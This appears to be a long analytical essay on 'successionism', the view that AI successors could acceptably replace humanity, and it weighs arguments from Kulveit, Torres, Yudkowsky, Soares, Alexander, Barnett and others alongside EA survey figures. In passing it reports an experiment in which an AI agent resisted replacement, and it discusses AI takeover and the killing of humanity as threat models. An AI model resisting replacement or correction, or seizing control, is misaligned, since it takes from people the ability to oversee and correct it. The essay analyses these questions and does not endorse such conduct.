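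Kulveit explains why successionism appeals to people before he answers its arguments. In his account, AI developers know the arguments that AI might be catastrophic but also want to be the heroes of their own story, and an ideology that presents replacement as noble relieves the strain between the two. The AI researcher Richard Ngo was annoyed that Kulveit psychologised his opponents before responding to their arguments, which he called bad form. Ngo also said that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the ideology of doom, and accepted that he could have used several examples.

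Ngo's complaint is fair, especially since each argument in the appendix is only a few sentences long, but it doesn't show that any of the arguments is wrong. Kulveit later defended the diagnosis by claiming that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind. Shiller has argued for engineering humanity's extinction, so at least one philosopher endorses some form of successionism, but a single example does little to refute Kulveit's claim.

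Bengio focuses more on the successionists' power than on their reasons. According to Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who’s going to control that power?*, he told CNBC that some people "might be happy to see humanity replaced by machines". He called them a fringe but warned that they could have a lot of power. This is a more practical form of Kulveit's concern about force, since a handful of people able to build a successor might not need anyone else's agreement.

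In the *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*, Bengio also says he fears that someone will build machines that are superior to people and attached to their own wishes instead of ours. "I personally think this should be criminalized," he says, and compares it to human cloning. The comparison suggests that he objects to more than bad machines, since many people oppose cloning even though a clone would presumably be as decent as anyone else. Bengio's rule would likewise cover a kind and happy successor if it followed its own wishes.

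But he describes what such builders are doing as "playing dice", which is an objection to the odds, and someone could in theory improve the odds. His comment on the Statement on Superintelligence also shows that he does not object to very capable AI as such. The two positions are consistent if the superintelligence keeps doing what people want, since it would then be a very powerful servant rather than a successor.

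### Losing what nobody understands

Kulveit also argues in his appendix that people don't yet understand consciousness, meaning or value, so by replacing humanity they may irreversibly destroy something valuable that they had not noticed. He suspects that much of what is good about humans is real but too subtle to put into an explicit argument.

This argument about irreversible choices applies if there is a fair chance that the successor lacks something important and that nobody can tell, even if the successor isn't bad. It gets weaker as understanding improves, because someone who knew what consciousness is and could test for it would have one less reason to wait. Ignorance therefore justifies a long delay, but it would justify a permanent refusal only if some things about humans stayed unknowable.

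*A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* develops the argument for readers who feel no loyalty to humans. The name comes from LessWrong user Cleo Nardo, who described two types of people. "Mundane Mandy" wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies. "Galaxy-brain Gavin" wants intelligence to flourish over the long run, in whatever form. Nardo suggested that they divide the universe, with Mandy getting everything within a billion light years and Gavin the rest. Someone replied that Mandy currently doesn't want to gamble everything she cares about on Gavin's small chance of utopia.

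The essay is meant to persuade Gavin to side with Mandy anyway. Its main example is "Ants 2.0", which have the bodies of ants and the intelligence of pigeons but lack the instincts to dig nests, lay scent trails to food, sting predators or look after their young. If they replaced all the ordinary ants, they would soon die out, because a pigeon isn't clever enough to work out what ordinary ants do for their colony by instinct. Human genes likewise hold the results of billions of years of trial and error, and a superintelligence might lack some trait that humans have without knowing it.

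The suggested example is the right degree of stability. Each human generation resembles the last closely enough to keep its good qualities but differs enough to adapt. An AI that rewrites itself might be too cautious and stagnate, or too bold and fall apart. Destroying humanity is comparatively easy, so an AI could do that and then fail at everything afterwards.

One reader asked why Gavin couldn't put AI in charge and keep humans around to help whenever it got stuck. The answer was that the AI might get stuck because of its values, and people would then need enough control to change the AI against its will. The essay cites as evidence an Anthropic experiment in which an AI agent resisted replacement even by a more capable model with the same goals. Such an AI, once in power, would not accept an improved version of itself.

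That is a good reason not to give up control too early, but the ants are a weaker one. Pigeons can't study ants, whereas a superintelligence could study humans for as long as it liked and test whether it could manage without them before it tried. The essay also relies on the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last. It counts humanity's record from the first living matter, but every extinct species had just as long an ancestry. The whole argument is addressed to someone who would welcome a successor that kept flourishing, so if Gavin accepts it, he will oppose only a bad successor.

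### Control, experience and plastic trees

*Alignment and succession*, the first post in a 2026 series against successionism on the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes two forms of the view. Control successionism is the view that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe with no humans or other organic life, where only AIs experienced anything, would still be morally good and could be better than a human future.

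Control successionism can be realised without the experiential kind, as in a world where AI governs contented people. The reverse is also possible, because humans could steer the future until they disappeared, having arranged in detail for conscious machines to replace them. In demanding that no posthuman should marginalise *Homo sapiens*, Torres rejects something close to control successionism, while the worry about replacement in the strict sense concerns the experiential kind.

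The blogger doesn't reject every kind of control successionism, and calls the prospect of governments working quite differently with AIs, which might be provably incorruptible, "entirely reasonable". The version that troubles the blogger is that people should not choose or judge at all, even about their own lives. Many proposals fall between these two. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. These AIs would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, which the pseudonymous author thinks is much better than locking in current values. This will appeal to readers who believe that people are often wrong about morality, but those who share Panickssery's worry will notice that moral reflection could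 lead such an AI to a world without her descendants.

As defined, experiential successionism is a judgement about which universe would be good, and it doesn't imply that anyone should bring that universe about. Panickssery could accept that a world of kind and happy AIs would be good, perhaps better than this one, and still refuse to trade her family for it. But she wants to reject the judgement itself, which she blames on a habit of treating moral value as something abstract, with no essential connection to human beings.

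The forest example is meant to expose this habit. You are walking in a forest when a "forest successionist" offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones that are greener and have more birdsong. You say that you like real plants, and the successionist asks what exactly you like about them. You mention that they grow, smell nice, clean the air, shelter insects and rustle in the wind. The successionist replies that advanced technology can do all of those things to a greater degree, and that by refusing, you are depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

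The successionist can improve on everything you listed about the forest, but your list was incomplete. If an AI maximized those properties and ignored everything else, you couldn't be sure that it had kept what you loved. The blogger thinks the same is true of happiness, love and meaning.

The blogger then tests some of the properties that people in the technology industry propose as the source of all value:

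| Proposed source of value | What the maximum looks like |
|---|---|
| Complexity, in the usual mathematical sense | Random noise with no structure |
| Entropy | A thin cloud of gas |
| Negentropy, its opposite | Absolute zero, with nothing moving |

"Intelligence" passes the test only because nobody has defined it precisely enough to find its maximum. Faggella avoids the problem by coining his own term, "potentia".

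Several readers were unimpressed by the forest. One complained that a plastic forest is obviously worse and that the blogger should have tried to imagine a better one. This reader described trees as tall as redwoods with natural handholds for climbing, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack people. Existing American forests are not especially good forests either, since loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwoods and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. Another reader sided with the forest successionist.

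The reply shows that the example doesn't rule out improvement, and that using plastic made the example too easy. But its author wanted the superforest to exist alongside other forests, because "there is value in variety", and would replace only some of the poorer ones, which is far short of replacing every forest. A difference between forests and people also helps the blogger's argument. Visitors will notice if the new forest lacks something and can plant trees, but no human will be left to notice if the new minds lack something that humans had.

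The table of maximums applies to fewer people than the blogger suggests. It works against anyone who wants as much as possible of a single quantity, but not against someone who would like Claude 17 to be their heir because it is wise, funny and kind. That person isn't maximising anything and is using ordinary human judgement.

In the same essay, the blogger thinks the beauty of mathematics draws many scientists towards successionism. The blogger replies that when you contemplate mathematics and feel its value, you have evidence that your brain contemplating mathematics is valuable, but not that mathematics would be valuable with nobody there. This is a good reply to someone who wants to fill the universe with elegant structures, but a conscious AI would be somebody, and it could presumably contemplate mathematics too.

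The blogger proposes "a certain territoriality", in which people may protect themselves, keep their part of the universe and want things without proving that their wants are optimal. One reader asked why an AI shouldn't be territorial too, and claim everything. AI developers also have desires, and many of them want to build a successor. If each party pursues what it wants, the developers may build their AI, which may then take over the universe.

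This can be partly answered, because defending your own territory doesn't entitle you to take someone else's. An AI that seized the whole universe therefore couldn't use human self-defence as an excuse. But the same reader noted that humans might lose their position gradually, without anyone's property rights being violated. A conscious AI that already existed would also have a territory to defend. The blogger concedes that people might treat sentient AIs terribly, and another reader asked what would follow if keeping humans in control caused enormous suffering among AIs. A right to protect one's own kind doesn't settle that question, because humans and AIs would both have it.

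### How much gradual change would they accept?

None of these writers defends *Homo sapiens* exactly as it is. The table shows how far each writer goes in rejecting AI successors, and covers those whose essays discuss the question at some length.

| Writer or essay | A conscious, kind and happy AI successor | If humanity chose it | Gradual change to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery | Refuses it, unless extinction is nearly inevitable | Still objects, since choosing it is what she rejects | Acceptable if each generation endorses it |
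| Kulveit | Refuses it now | Might accept "some handover" by a much wiser humanity | Wants smarter and wiser biological humans |
| *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* | Doubts that it would go on flourishing | Not discussed | Expects humans to keep improving, but not too fast |
| No Set Gauge | Refuses a world of AIs alone | Accepts AI in government, but not AI steering people's lives | Mentions uploading, altered biology and merging with AI without rejecting them |

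Panickssery does not object to the gradual evolution of apes into humans, in which each generation came from the one before and none was replaced. She contrasts this with a hypothetical in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She counts this as replacement, even though nobody dies violently and the llamas are better than the chimps.

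Her readers asked about faster versions, such as one in which she and her family move into a computer, evolve there at enormous speed and send their descendants out to repopulate the world. She says this might be fine if the simulation had no bugs, the uploads really were her family, and every generation in between lived a full life. She values her children for themselves, not for the grandchildren they might produce. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own distant descendant, but she might if she could reflect on each step and endorse it.

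In practice she would rather leave the job to biology and evolution, because the risk of getting a faster process wrong is too high. But her principle doesn't protect *Homo sapiens*, since she might welcome the beings who came out of the simulation even though they would not belong to the species. She objects to a break in the line of descent. She would therefore reject an AI that companies train on human writing, however human it seems, but could accept a much stranger being descended from her great-grandchildren. Torres is stricter and would reject even such descendants if they displaced *Homo sapiens*.

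Requiring endorsement for each step may also protect less than it appears to. A reader named Mo described changing so much between 2010 and 2025 that the younger Mo would have been horrified. Mo resisted the changes for months but now approves of all of them. If changing people also changes what they approve of, a long series of approved steps could end in a place nobody at the beginning would have accepted. Panickssery could require the approval of earlier generations as well as later ones, but the dead can't give it, and her own ape ancestors were never asked to approve the changes that led to humans.

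Another reader warned that most people might decide, after careful reflection, that having an unenhanced child was a form of abuse, because the child would suffer more and live a worse life than necessary. That decision would pass Kulveit's test, since a wiser humanity would have made it without force or trickery. But Panickssery would still want children like herself, and she might not be allowed to have them.

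## Do Yudkowsky, Soares and others object only to a bad successor?

In early 2023, Yudkowsky said he had "basic moral questions" about whether people should go on having human children once they could have transhuman ones instead. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger from superintelligence. With Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, he wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Few people are better known than these two for warning that AI will kill everyone, so what they would think of a good successor matters a great deal to the anti-human charge.

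In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is misleading. On Torres's reading, they mean that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence *soon*. They would like people to build it once it is safe, because they expect it to bring immortality, mind uploading and the settlement of space. But Torres argues that the posthumans who populated that future would have no use for *Homo sapiens*, so even a controlled superintelligence would end the species.

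Part of Torres's case repeats the argument about definitions, which has the same weakness as before. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that humanity should not "go extinct and be replaced by something bleak", which is not a fear of final extinction. Torres also has new and much stronger evidence from three recorded conversations and a MIRI report.

### Three conversations

In a 2024 debate on the podcast MLST, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, Yudkowsky told Wolfram, a computer scientist, that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism. "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better," he said. He probably meant morally better, since the episode's published contents include about three minutes on "species succession", followed by a discussion of consciousness and of whether AI systems would preserve what people value. He can hardly have meant more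 intelligent, because he argues that a superintelligence would be more intelligent than people and would kill them anyway.

Torres is right to take Yudkowsky's remark at face value. Yudkowsky might have been granting an opponent's premise to argue that even somebody relaxed about succession ought to worry, but he has said similar things too often for that to be likely. The remark is about as clear a statement of opposition to a bad successor as anyone has made.

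Yudkowsky went further with Faggella. If "sacrificing all of humanity" were the only way, and a reliable way, to create godlike superintelligences that still cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun, he said, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." He also insisted that people do not actually face this trade-off.

The Trajectory released the interview, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, on 24 January 2025 as part of a series about governing AGI. The title refers to a different route, making people more capable first. The Trajectory has a separate series for conversations about worthy successors, so Yudkowsky was not there to argue for sacrificing humanity. His answer is still the most important evidence in Torres's article. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical, humanity could live on without ever creating such beings, but he would give that up to create them, so he ranks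 replacement above survival.

Yudkowsky would be giving up eight billion living people so that better beings could come into existence, which is close to the exchange that Panickssery refuses to make with her own family. Comparing him to a doctor who wants to save everyone, but would let one patient die if that were the only way to save a whole ward, is a weak defense because the people on the ward already exist and his superintelligences don't. He also didn't make the trade depend on humanity's agreement, at least in the words Torres quotes.

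Torres reports that the trade is hypothetical and writes that Yudkowsky would "happily" make it if he had to, although Yudkowsky's word was "ultimately". Later in the article, however, Torres writes that Yudkowsky would sacrifice all of humanity to bring about his utopia, without mentioning that this would have to be the only way.

The remark that has attracted the most attention comes from a question-and-answer session for listeners of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. Truthdig reports that Yudkowsky suggested people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and turn the planet into a park. The *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless Follow Up Q and A*, which LessWrong users corrected by hand, shows the reasoning that led him to the remark.

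One of the hosts, Ryan Sean Adams, asked Yudkowsky to imagine that in a hundred years humanity was still alive and coexisting with a superintelligence, and to explain how that had happened. Yudkowsky disliked the word "coexistence", which he thought came from a bad analogy with humans and cows. He predicted that somebody would have solved alignment, and that if any humans were alive, the superintelligences would be "quite nice to them". Then he raised his doubts about human children, and wondered whether people in their present form were "kind of too sad in some ways". He described a happy future of "beings of light" having fun in a vast computer powered by the Sun. He added that people might be sentimental enough to clear the Earth and keep it as a park, and even to maintain the Sun past its natural life so that the park would last.

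In context, the park is the sentimental option. The alternative was presumably to take the planet apart for materials, since he had just mentioned taking apart the Sun. "Clear off" could mean that people move elsewhere or that they die. Moving fits better, because people's own feelings are the reason for keeping the park, and because he had just said he could see the case for letting people already alive choose eternal youth with no changes to their brains. Torres also quotes the sentence about eternal youth, but still presents the park as part of a plan in which the species is "ultimately eliminated".

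The kinder reading is still alarming. Yudkowsky did not explain what would happen to somebody who wanted to stay on Earth. He also compared having an unenhanced child, when a better option existed, to deliberately having a severely disabled one, in language that Torres rightly finds offensive. If everyone came to share his doubts, no more *Homo sapiens* would be born. Those already alive might live forever, so the species would not strictly be extinct, but it would be a small group in a world run by others. This marginalisation would fail Torres's test even if nobody were forced into anything.

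Torres leaves out two important parts of Yudkowsky's remarks. Yudkowsky said that he had friends who "disagree with me so much about this point", and laughed, but Torres replaced this with an ellipsis. Yudkowsky also said that a glorious future was "always the point" for everyone who had been in the field for a long time, then corrected himself: "Maybe not literally everyone, but like, the whole old crew." Torres ends the quotation before the correction and then claims that everyone in the AI safety camp has always been fighting for such a future. The old crew founded much of the field, so the remark is evidence about where AI safety came from, but it is poor evidence about the people who have joined since.

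### "Someday" or "as quickly as possible"?

MIRI opposes building superintelligence now, but not forever. In a footnote to a 2024 report that Truthdig quotes, MIRI wrote that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic", and that humanity should build them, but only once it knows how to do so safely. By then MIRI was also calling for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. These positions are compatible, since wanting today's developers to stop doesn't rule out hoping that someone succeeds later.

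Torres changes "someday" to "as quickly as possible". That is true only in that the authors would not wait once it was safe, and Yudkowsky thinks that safety is a very long way off. He told Bankless listeners that nobody knows how to get a powerful AI to put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the world. He meant identical down to the cells, a task only a very powerful AI could do. He compared hoping for an unexpected solution to hoping that a patient's body will suddenly fight off stage-four cancer. Soares has written that the main purpose of restricting AI is to give humanity as much time as it needs.

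Torres instead wants a permanent ban, as does the campaign group Stop AI. The reason is partly technical. A superintelligence would keep learning and rewriting its own code, and Torres, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compares a guarantee that every future version will be safe to a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain in their book that the problem is solvable in principle, but Torres sees no reason to believe them.

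If Torres is right about this, nobody will ever meet MIRI's condition, so its policy amounts to a permanent ban. Torres and MIRI agree that efforts to build superintelligence should stop now. Their only current disagreement about policy is over what will happen, though they hope for very different things.

Torres also says the authors hide their hopes from their readers. Torres quotes their statement that "Humanity could still decide not to build it" and objects that it sounds like a case for never building superintelligence, which is not their view. The objection is reasonable, although the statement is true whether or not anyone builds superintelligence later.

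Yudkowsky and Soares played down their hopes but did not conceal them. Torres mocks them for wanting to "fill the stars with fun and wonder", a phrase from a footnote in the book. The word "bleak" is another clue, because a person who objected to every replacement would not need it. A reader who skips footnotes could still finish all 230 pages believing that the two want ordinary humans to run the world for ever. Unlike the organisers of a joint statement, they had a whole book and needed no signatures, so they could have given the subject a page, though they would have lost some allies by doing so.

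### What Soares would count as a win

Soares has been much franker in essays for people who already follow AI safety. He calls himself a transhumanist and has worried that his warnings make him sound like an opponent of superintelligence. He would count it as a win if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and enjoyed themselves in ways he could barely understand. He does not think a bright future must have humans living in it. By his own account, then, he objects only to bad AI successors.

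He expects the AI that companies are likely to build to be a very bad successor. Natural selection made humans care a little about strangers, and even about other species, through a long series of accidents. He sees no reason why training AI to perform well should produce the same kind of concern. He thinks the most likely result is a machine that fills the universe with something pointless, such as tiny molecular squiggles, and that probably isn't conscious and so can't enjoy them. He has estimated a chance of about 90% that, out of hundreds of different superintelligences built at random, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious, though he describes such figures as rough guesses.

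Soares imagines a race of intelligent ants to explain why good values do not come automatically. Humans might be charmed by the ant-queen and wish her well, but this would not make her wish them well in return, and she might want to lay her eggs in their corpses. The wish for all kinds of creatures to flourish is a human wish, even though it extends to non-humans, and an AI will have it only if somebody works out how to put it there.

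This is a good reply to Page's confidence in free digital minds, but it doesn't answer Torres, because Soares agrees with Page about what future to aim for. One reader of Soares's essay disagreed, cheerfully calling himself a "human-centric carbon chauvinist". He asked why his selfish desires should count for less than his broad and inclusive ones if both are only human desires. Panickssery could ask the same question. If no values are objective, preferring one's own species is as legitimate as loving alien minds, and Soares's preference for the second reflects only his own values.

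His hopes do not depend on thinking badly of humans. He once estimated what would happen if people never built advanced AI or greatly enhanced their own minds, and no aliens interfered. He gave relative odds of 10, 50, 2, 5, 5, 1 and roughly 0 to seven grades of outcome, from "strong utopia", which realises at least 95% of the future's potential value, down to "strong dystopia". Those odds imply about an 82% chance (60 in 73) of at least a "weak utopia", which he defines as no worse than a universe full of glorious and merely human civilisations.

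Most people would be overjoyed with that future. Soares calls it a huge tragedy compared with what a friendly superintelligence could achieve, and MIRI probably meant the same by "tragic". So Torres is right that a world run by *Homo sapiens* forever would disappoint these authors. But someone who thought ordinary humans were worthless would not give them such good odds. Soares also thinks a friendly superintelligence might set up some guardrails and then hand many of the choices back, giving ordinary people a large say in what happened next, including what sorts of mind they built or became.

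### Would a good successor keep people?

Whether any of this would end the species depends on how posthumans would treat the remaining humans. Torres expects posthumans to see *Homo sapiens* as a useless relic that wastes valuable resources, while Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be nice to any humans who remain. If Yudkowsky is right, the authors' hopes would be much less threatening, and Torres gives little argument for the opposite prediction.

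The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on how people should regard minds unlike their own, supplies a better argument than Torres does, though he is not making Torres's case. He points out that utilitarians have a version of the paperclip problem. If what matters is the total amount of some ideal experience, human bodies produce it inefficiently, and a powerful AI could produce far more with the same atoms. An AI that cared about nothing else would have as much reason as a paperclip maximiser to kill everyone alive today and use their atoms, though the universe it made might be full of joy.

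A successor could be "better" than humans by one respectable moral theory and still kill them all. The superintelligences in Yudkowsky's hypothetical care about each other, but they could fit his description without caring about us. To be safe for humans, a good successor would need some respect for weaker creatures that were there before it, as well as a capacity for joy.

Soares's readers argued about whether wise and kind beings would have that respect. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it was normal to care a little about what weak creatures want, and that decent people trying to help someone will change their approach if the person objects. Another participant predicted that, on reflection, he would probably have no special concern for the minds alive in 2022 over possible minds that seemed more worthy of it. Christiano replied that he did not believe humanity would give up 99%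 of its kindness towards existing creatures for the sake of utilitarian optimisation, however long it reflected. He added that most people would be sceptical of the idea.

Christiano is probably right about most people. But the other participant was talking about himself, and his prediction is close to what Torres fears. If people with his outlook chose the values of a superintelligence, Torres's claim that a safe superintelligence would also end *Homo sapiens* would look much more plausible.

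Yudkowsky's older answer to whose values an AI should use is coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act on the wishes that converge. It would not impose anyone's present opinions on everyone else. This provides a kind of consent, but only from an imaginary, improved humanity. Real people might be horrified by what their improved selves agreed to, and they would have no veto.

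It also assumes that the wishes would converge, and Carlsmith asks how similar people's values are. Yudkowsky has long argued that a small error in an AI's values could ruin the future. If so, a small difference between two people's values might also ruin it, at least from one person's point of view. Each would then have a reason to keep the other from controlling the future. An argument that began as a warning about AI could therefore lead a few people to fight over that control, while most of humanity had no part in it.

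### How far the quotations reach

Torres writes that Yudkowsky and Soares "don't actually care about whether our species goes extinct". The Faggella interview is supposed to support this claim, but it is evidence against it. Yudkowsky treated the loss of humanity as a sacrifice, which implies that he values humanity, and said he would accept it only if there were no other way to get something he values even more. He can be quite wrong about what would justify that sacrifice and still care about humanity.

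In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres divides people who favour extinction into two groups. Some, such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, want humans to die out without successors, while others advocate replacing humans with something superior. Torres calls the worldview of Yudkowsky and Soares a variant of the second position. Judging by the quotations, they would accept replacement in certain circumstances, which falls short of advocating it. Shiller, who argues for engineered extinction, does advocate replacement.

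Torres's argument has a similar problem when it comes to enhancement. Yudkowsky would like people to become posthuman, but thinks living people should be able to decline. Torres describes the result as a new race that will "usurp" humanity. If a woman chose to upload her mind and then changed it beyond recognition over a thousand years, there would be one fewer member of *Homo sapiens*, but she would not have usurped anybody. Torres is entitled to regret her choice and to worry about the pressure on everyone else to follow her, but neither is grounds for saying that Yudkowsky wants her gone.

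The quotations establish that two of the most prominent people warning about human extinction would accept humanity being replaced by a good enough successor. One of them said he would sacrifice everyone alive for it if there were no other way. They want far more than the survival of the species, and most people who bought their book probably didn't know that. The part of the anti-human charge about accepting replacement is therefore correct for these two.

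The claim that Yudkowsky and Soares object only to a bad successor is harder to extend to their colleagues. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a criticism of Torres's broader theory, grants that the TESCREAL label usefully points out the philosophy behind many conversations in Silicon Valley, but notes that it covers both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who "don't agree on much". Andreessen wants companies to build AI as fast as they can. Torres could reply that the two men share a vision of the future and disagree only about the danger, which may be true. But a label that fits both of them can't show what either would do about a successor, let alone what a newer researcher who has never wanted to upload human minds thinks.

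### Other people's conditions

Others besides Yudkowsky and Soares attach conditions to their opposition. Kulveit allows for some kind of handover by a much wiser humanity. In *The Precipice*, Ord defines humanity to include any new kinds of moral agent that people might give rise to. This is more careful than Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life", since a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips is presumably not a moral agent. But humanity in Ord's sense could outlast *Homo sapiens*, which is the consequence Torres complains about. We can't infer from this definition whether Ord would regret the loss of our species.

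Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, asked in a 2018 essay when it would be good for an AI that is not aligned with human wishes to take control of the future. He separated this from the question of whether an AI deserves moral consideration, because a being can deserve kind treatment without deserving to run the world. He thought that some unaligned AIs might make good successors and others would not, and warned people not to let sympathy for a machine decide the matter. He still believes that society should strongly avoid an AI takeover, and that there is about a 50% chance that one would kill billions of people.

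Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whose readers include many people in AI safety, gives the fullest list of conditions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he writes that he used to see an unbridgeable gap between people like Page and those like Musk, but can imagine stories that would put him on either side. In the optimistic story, humans and AIs live peacefully together until the AIs and some cyborgs set off to settle the galaxy. These settlers have art, philosophy and political squabbles, and remember their human forebears fondly. The humans stay on Earth or die out, "maybe because sexbots were more fun than real relationships". In the pessimistic story, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone. He expects something in between, which he could regard as a catastrophe or as "basically fine", depending on the details.

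The details he cares about most are these:

| What Alexander would look for | Why he doesn't take it for granted |
|---|---|
| The AIs are conscious | Consciousness may come with only a few kinds of information processing, and present AI has nothing like human brain waves |
| They are separate individuals | Millions of copies of a model working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation |
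| They care about art, science and philosophy | Any AI would need some physics, but a taste for music may be an accident of the human brain |

Alexander is most confident that people will not merge with AI, at least not by default. Altman hopes a merge would save humans from fading away. Alexander notes that surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. He argues that a brain chip that does sums is not much better than a handheld calculator, and that a real merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be yours. A merger also might not help for long. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time anyone can merge with AI, the human half will only slow it down. If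 he is right, Altman's best case is not available, and humans will either stay in charge of AI or hand over to it.

Even if the AIs met every condition, Alexander would feel what he calls "a residual core of resistance". He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. He bets that even Page would fight them. Alexander doesn't think this is prejudice, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to object when English colonists tried to wipe them out. He argues that everyone has a right to life, liberty and property, and that aliens willing to violate it are not as superior to us as they think. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace people by force.

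This condition does more than the others to protect people alive now. A successor that killed humans to make room for itself would show that it was not worthy. The condition would also rule out the trade that Yudkowsky told Faggella he would make, although in that case the human who sacrificed everyone else would be at fault, and the superintelligences might be blameless.

In Alexander's optimistic story, *Homo sapiens* may disappear without any crime, because people preferred the company of machines and stopped having children. Torres and Panickssery would both still object to this outcome. Alexander says only that AIs he could accept will not appear by default, and that building a successor people could be proud of takes the same work as building one they could trust with decisions about humanity's fate.

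## How common is each view among people who work on AI safety?

Yudkowsky, Soares and Alexander have each described a successor they could accept, but the charge of being anti-human is made against a whole movement. In her essay against successionism, Panickssery wrote that "a large fraction of the AI safety and alignment community" endorses replacement by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI, and would prefer this to a slower future in which human descendants spread over the planets.

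Most of the published guesses are about AI developers, who are easy to confuse with safety advocates. Some people belong to both groups, because AI companies employ alignment researchers, but a figure for developers is weak evidence of how common a view is among advocates.

### Two impressions of one community

Panickssery gives no number and calls her claim an impression. One reader of her essay replied, "I don't think this is true," and expected an aligned superintelligence to stop people from dying and then more or less turn itself off, since people would rather solve physics and explore the universe themselves. But that is a prediction about a well-made AI, not evidence of what safety researchers hope for. Another reader suspected that many declared successionists were trolling. Some people who post on X probably are, but trolling can't explain Shiller's published argument for engineering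 human extinction or Yudkowsky's careful answer to Faggella.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI for other effective altruists, has nearly the opposite impression. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he argues that those who want to slow AI down are attached to the human species, although they present their case as impartial. He says they argue that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. Barnett thinks this argument works for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind, but not obviously for AI, which could go on to build its own civilisation. Somebody who cared equally about all conscious beings would have to show that the AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one, and Barnett has seen few serious attempts to do so. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on "an implicit speciesist assumption".

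He draws on several years of conversations and reading, and says he is not describing all or even most effective altruists. His inference also has a gap, because support for a delay doesn't show whether someone opposes any replacement of humans on principle or only replacement by a bad successor. Soares would be delighted by a good successor, yet his campaign to stop AI looks much the same from outside as one run by someone who loves the human species for its own sake.

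Barnett's readers gave more direct answers. One was "happy to bite the bullet" and said they valued the continuation of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another, replying to Barnett's *A reflection on the posts I have written*, claimed that nobody believes human extinction might be fine if it led to higher utility, and called the idea "basically a sort of Nazi-style view".

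A third reader said it was common, "but perhaps not well vocalized", to hold the utilitarian opinion that humans have no special significance as a source of well-being. On this view, most future well-being might come from "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much well-being as possible. The reader was still tempted to wait until people understood consciousness much better, and then reconsider. Readers of the same few posts ranged from firmly loyal to human civilisation to nearly indifferent about who or what enjoys the future.

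Barnett says that human extinction would be "a devastating tragedy" and that he doesn't want AI to replace anyone by force. He denies only that extinction would destroy all future value. He still expects his position to remain unpopular among effective altruists for a long time, and people have repeatedly objected when he has posted it.

Barnett and Panickssery are each arguing against a view they think is widespread, so they are likely to notice the people who hold it. They may also both be right. If a third of safety advocates would welcome a worthy successor and the rest would not, Panickssery could fairly call that third "a large fraction", and Barnett would still be unpopular.

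### A survey question about digital minds

No known survey has asked safety researchers whether replacement by AI would be acceptable. The nearest substitute is a question in the EA Survey, which asks effective altruists about their beliefs and priorities. Respondents rated how far they agreed that "most expected value in the future comes from digital minds' experiences", or from those of other nonbiological entities. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* has the results from an earlier edition. The survey's organisers posted the later results in the discussion of Barnett's *A reflection on the posts I have written*. The last column here is the remainder.

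| Respondents | Agreed | Disagreed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, earlier edition | 27% | 43% | 30% |
| Everyone, later edition | 22.2% | About 47% | About 31% |
| Those who rated AI risk a top priority, later edition | 36.6% | 29.6% | 33.8% |
| The most highly engaged effective altruists, later edition | 32.7% | 33.6% | 33.7% |

The people most worried about AI were more likely than other respondents to expect most of the future's value to come from digital minds. Those who rated AI risk only a *near-top* priority answered much like the whole sample. This somewhat supports Panickssery, since someone who expects little of the future's value to come from humans has less reason to insist that humans remain.

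However, the question is not about replacement. Someone could expect trillions of happy digital minds to live alongside a few billion humans who keep the Earth, and to account for most of the value because there are more of them. Uploaded humans would also count as nonbiological. A respondent who agreed might therefore still be horrified by human extinction. Someone who disagreed, perhaps because they thought conscious AI was unlikely, might accept a conscious successor if one did arrive. The share who would accept replacement could therefore be higher or lower than 36.6%.

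Effective altruists are also an imperfect sample of people who work on AI safety, because many who worry about AI don't work on it, and many AI safety workers are not effective altruists. Causation may also run in either direction. Concern about AI might lead people to think about digital minds, or a belief in vast numbers of digital minds might give them a special reason to worry about who designs those minds.

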